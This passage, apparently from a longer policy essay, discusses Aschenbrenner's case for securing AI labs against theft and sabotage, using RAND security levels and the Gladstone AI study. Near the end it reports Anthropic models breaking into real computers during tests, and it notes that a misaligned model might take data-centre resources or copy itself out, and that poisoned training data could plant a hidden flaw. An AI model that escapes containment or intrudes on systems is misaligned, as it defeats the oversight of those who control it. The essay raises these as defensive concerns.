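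Still, the past year counts against the mechanism he described. A serious demonstration came roughly when he expected it, and it pushed the government towards industry self-regulation. The government has become more involved with AI companies by buying from them, writing chip rules and fighting Anthropic in court, but it hasn't tried to run them. His prediction is hard to score because "some form" of project is vague. If a few large contracts and a voluntary review are enough, the prediction has nearly come true, but then it no longer supports his case for a single chain of command. If it requires a merged lab under government direction, the United States was hardly any closer to one in December 2026 than when he wrote.

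Aschenbrenner could accept all of this and be more worried. He thinks the labs will end up under government control whatever the White House prefers now, and that vetting staff, securing buildings and deciding who may give orders should happen before the emergency. If he is right, each year the labs are left to police themselves leaves less time to prepare.

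## The case for securing the AI labs first

Aschenbrenner wants the government to run AGI development partly because he thinks no private company can keep Chinese spies out. But the labs don't have to wait for a government project to improve their security, and some people who reject the rest of his argument want them to start now. If China can copy an American model soon after a lab trains it, the United States pays for both countries' progress, and training the next model faster won't extend the American lead by much.

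### What a rival could steal or damage

In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the theft of a model's weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The weights can take up terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. A thief could then run the model, train it further and ignore the developer's safeguards.

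Algorithmic secrets are the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to turn a stolen method into a working model, so North Korea would gain much less than China. But a thief who has them can use the method to improve every model they train afterwards. Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than model weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an expert can explain some of them in a short conversation.

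Insiders can take model weights or secrets. In early 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying AI code from his work laptop to take to China. Aschenbrenner writes that Google caught him only because he did other careless things, such as starting companies in China. Many insiders leak secrets without meaning to, for example at a party or a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that even weak attackers could easily exploit people and sloppy procedures.

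A saboteur could delay the leading country by months by damaging a data centre or tampering with equipment before it arrives. Each month of delay narrows the lead as much as a month the rival gains by theft.

### How theft changes the lead

Suppose the United States trains a model 12 months before China could train an equally good one. If China steals the weights three months after training ends, the lead shrinks to about three months, plus whatever time China needs to put the model to use. If that takes another month, the lead is four months. In general, if the theft happens after *t* months and the thief needs *u* months to use the model, the lead is

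*t* + *u*,

unless the original lead was already shorter than that.

The original lead does not appear in this formula, so a 24-month lead would shrink to the same four months. If the United States raced and finished the model six months earlier, and China stole it after the same delay, China would also have it six months earlier. Both countries would have less time for safety research, and neither would have gained on the other.

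Theft is not certain, of course. If *p* is the chance of a theft and *L* the original lead, the average lead is

(1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × (*t* + *u*).

If theft would cut any US lead to four months, a 12-month lead with an even chance of theft is worth eight months on average. Halving the chance of theft would raise that to ten months. To get the same result by racing, the United States would have to extend its original lead to 16 months.

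These sums probably exaggerate what China would gain from a single theft. China has far fewer advanced chips, so it could run fewer copies of the stolen model, and the American lab would already be working on the next one. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He is most afraid of China stealing a model that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion, because China could use that model to build its successors. With enough chips, China might not need to steal another model.

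Aschenbrenner argues that the country would be better off keeping its lead while working at 90% of full speed than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He is replying to the objection that strict security would slow American labs too much. Suppose the next model takes 12 months to build at full speed. At 90% it would take 13.3 months, which would reduce a 12-month lead to 10.7 months, far more than the four months left after a theft. If security prevented a theft that would otherwise be certain, it would be worthwhile as long as the lab worked at more than 60% of full speed. With the present lead of only seven months, that threshold rises to 80%.

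One company may still refuse to slow down by even 10%, because its American competitors would overtake it. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. Every lab would have to accept the same friction, which probably means the government would have to require it.

### The Harris study

One of the most detailed public accounts of the problem is *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. It draws on 12 months of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at leading labs, and people who build data centres.

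Harris and Harris concluded that all the leading American labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and that until the labs were secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and remove the company's most valuable weights. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work. Researchers also said that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that an expert could explain one of these insights to another expert in ten minutes.

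In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator described an attack costing less than $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. In the public version of their study, Harris and Harris leave out the method but say that simple add-ons could block the cheapest form of the attack. They also worried that data centres rely on Chinese parts for power and cooling, and on chips made in Taiwan.

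They warn that a lab racing to finish first could help China win. In their scenario, an American lab gets visibly close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to catch up. China then quietly sabotages the lab while its own companies finish the work.

Their recommendations include:

- new data centres that intelligence agencies help to design, because builders cannot add the strongest protections afterwards;
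- American production of critical components;
- regular warnings from the government to the labs about foreign threats, and help from the National Security Agency in fixing weaknesses;
- faster and more thorough background checks;
- a senior official responsible for AI control, and protection for researchers who disagree with their managers about risk.

Harris and Harris also want any national project to help disrupt similar projects abroad. Disrupting foreign projects goes well beyond security, and a country can protect its own labs without it.

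The claim about penetration warrants some caution because it rests mainly on the judgement of unnamed people, many of whom spent their careers looking for spies, and the redactions make it hard to check. The practical failures these people describe are more convincing, because a lab that leaves known security flaws unfixed for months is unlikely to stop a determined state.

### Which level the labs have reached

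*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobby hackers, and untargeted attacks by stronger groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders |
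| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added five matching levels for algorithmic secrets. The main principle is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information they need. A company can, for example, choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its methods.

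If China made stealing AGI a top priority, only SL5 would be enough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published in 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop states. That seems to be an improvement on 2024, when Google DeepMind admitted to being at the lowest level of its own scale, which corresponds to SL1. It later claimed SL2, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that. The same article criticised Anthropic for excluding many insiders from its security standard shortly before the company had to meet it. These ratings are estimates or the companies' own claims, so the differences between companies may not mean much.

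Even SL3 may overstate the labs' security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes an April 2026 incident in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos and failed to keep the group out.

Anthropic itself decided that its security was not good enough for the next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company delayed training its next model primarily to improve its alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

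Experts think higher levels would take much longer than six weeks. One told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, with massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. An earlier talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put SL5 at perhaps five years of research and development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is trying to reach that level without making the labs uncompetitive, and the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. If Aschenbrenner is right that an intelligence explosion will start in 2028 or 2029, a lab that began serious work on SL5 today might not finish in time.

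### The 2024 leak forecast

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the most important AGI discoveries to China within one to two years, or by June 2026 at the latest. He meant algorithmic secrets, especially the methods that would take models beyond simply learning from internet text. He expected these secrets, if protected, to be worth as much to American labs as 10 to 100 times more compute.

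There is still no public proof that he was right. The thefts from Google in 2022 and 2023 happened before he made the forecast. So did the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, in which a hacker took information about the company's technology. The distillation that American agencies alleged in September 2026 doesn't count either, because distillation doesn't require a spy inside the lab.

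Chinese labs built strong reasoning models soon after OpenAI did, which is consistent with either a leak or good research. DeepSeek published several methods of its own that made training much more efficient, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute its success at least partly to such innovations.

The distillation campaigns are mild evidence against the most extreme claims about Chinese theft. Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research and code. Companies that had the weights of the best American models would have little reason to send those models millions of requests through false accounts. But Chinese spies might have stolen the weights without sharing them with those companies, and a company that had stolen methods could still want a rival's answers as training data.

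A successful theft may stay secret for decades, so the lack of public proof is weaker evidence against this forecast than it would be against most. The forecast remains unproven, but the weaknesses it was based on were real, and his case for better security doesn't depend on whether the breakthroughs leaked when he predicted.

### What strict security would cost

Aschenbrenner's own requirements are severe. They include data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in secure rooms, constant monitoring, and several people's approval before anyone can run code. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, replied that SL5 would apply the strictest rules only to small groups, because most work at a lab doesn't involve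 direct access to the full weights of a leading model.

Nevo's reply is convincing for weights but less so for secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to reduce productivity more when labs protect secrets, because protecting ideas means restricting ordinary work. They say a lab might need to limit remote work, travel and communication at the two highest security levels. A sensible compromise would be to protect weights very strictly and apply similar rules only to the few methods that would help a rival most.

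Vetting could also drive away the people who give American labs their advantage. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad, and AI Frontiers cites a measure by which nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives in China and targets some American citizens of Chinese origin. They also recognise how much Chinese researchers have contributed, and want to expand a programme that lets national laboratories hire vetted foreigners.

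Excluding people by nationality would be unfair to most of them and could help China. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communist sympathies. He went back to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. Vetting isn't reliable either. Klaus Fuchs was cleared to work at Los Alamos and, despite its fences and censors, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

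Aschenbrenner supports secrecy with a wartime example. The physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about his measurements of graphite, so German scientists had nothing to check their own mistaken measurement against, and they turned to heavy water instead. A few people had to keep that secret for only a short time, but Fuchs's case suggests that keeping a whole programme secret for years is much harder.

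Secrecy can also hide danger from the people who should know about it. Anthropic has already withheld evidence about its models' risks from the public to avoid helping competitors. Compartmentalisation would go further, because fewer people inside the company would know enough to notice a problem. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop state attackers would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

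Some of this damage is avoidable. A lab can keep its weights secret and still publish its test results, and evaluators with security clearance could work inside it. But outsiders would have to trust those evaluators, and in a national project the government might both choose the evaluators and run the labs.

To other countries, better locks on existing American data centres would not look much like preparation for war, but moving the best researchers to a hidden site would, especially if the project also sabotaged foreign labs. A hidden site would also make a treaty harder to verify. The US government should therefore protect known sites where it can and tell other countries roughly what those sites are for.

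### Security without the race

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) rejects most of the case for racing. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He still supports Amodei's proposal to make companies assess their risks, including security risks, each time they start training or using a new leading model.

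These positions are compatible, because a slowdown is less risky when rivals cannot steal what the slower country already has. A treaty would also be more stable, since a government that complied wouldn't have to fear that someone else would steal its best model and keep developing it. Preparing for a treaty might not slow development much. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay, during which its other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That is disappointing for anyone who wants a slowdown, but it suggests that a company could take time to improve its security without losing much progress.

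Someone who doesn't care which country leads may still worry that terrorists or a small dictatorship could steal a model. A thief can remove the model's safeguards, undoing years of work to stop it from helping with biological weapons.

Security can also help contain the AI itself. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart recommends treating advanced models as a new kind of insider threat, since a misaligned model might try to take control of resources inside the data centre. A system that stops an employee from copying the weights could also stop a model from copying itself. After Anthropic's models broke into real computers during tests, the company described the incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) as a failure of operational security as well as of alignment. Harris and Harris add that an enemy with access to the training data could plant a hidden flaw and gain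 control of the finished model, so even a perfectly designed method of control could fail in an insecure lab.

These reasons depend only on the claim that an advanced model could do serious harm, either in the wrong hands or by acting on its own. They hold even if AGI would not give its first owner a decisive advantage and China is not racing towards it.

The strongest objection comes from people who fear a monopoly on AI more than its spread. If several countries had equally good models, no single government or company could dominate the others, and leaks would help bring that about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question of whether advanced methods should spread widely "highly contested" and do not try to answer it. But theft is a poor way to share power, because it gives the model to whoever has the best spies. A government that wanted others to have the technology could choose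 who received it and on what conditions, but only while it still controlled the weights.
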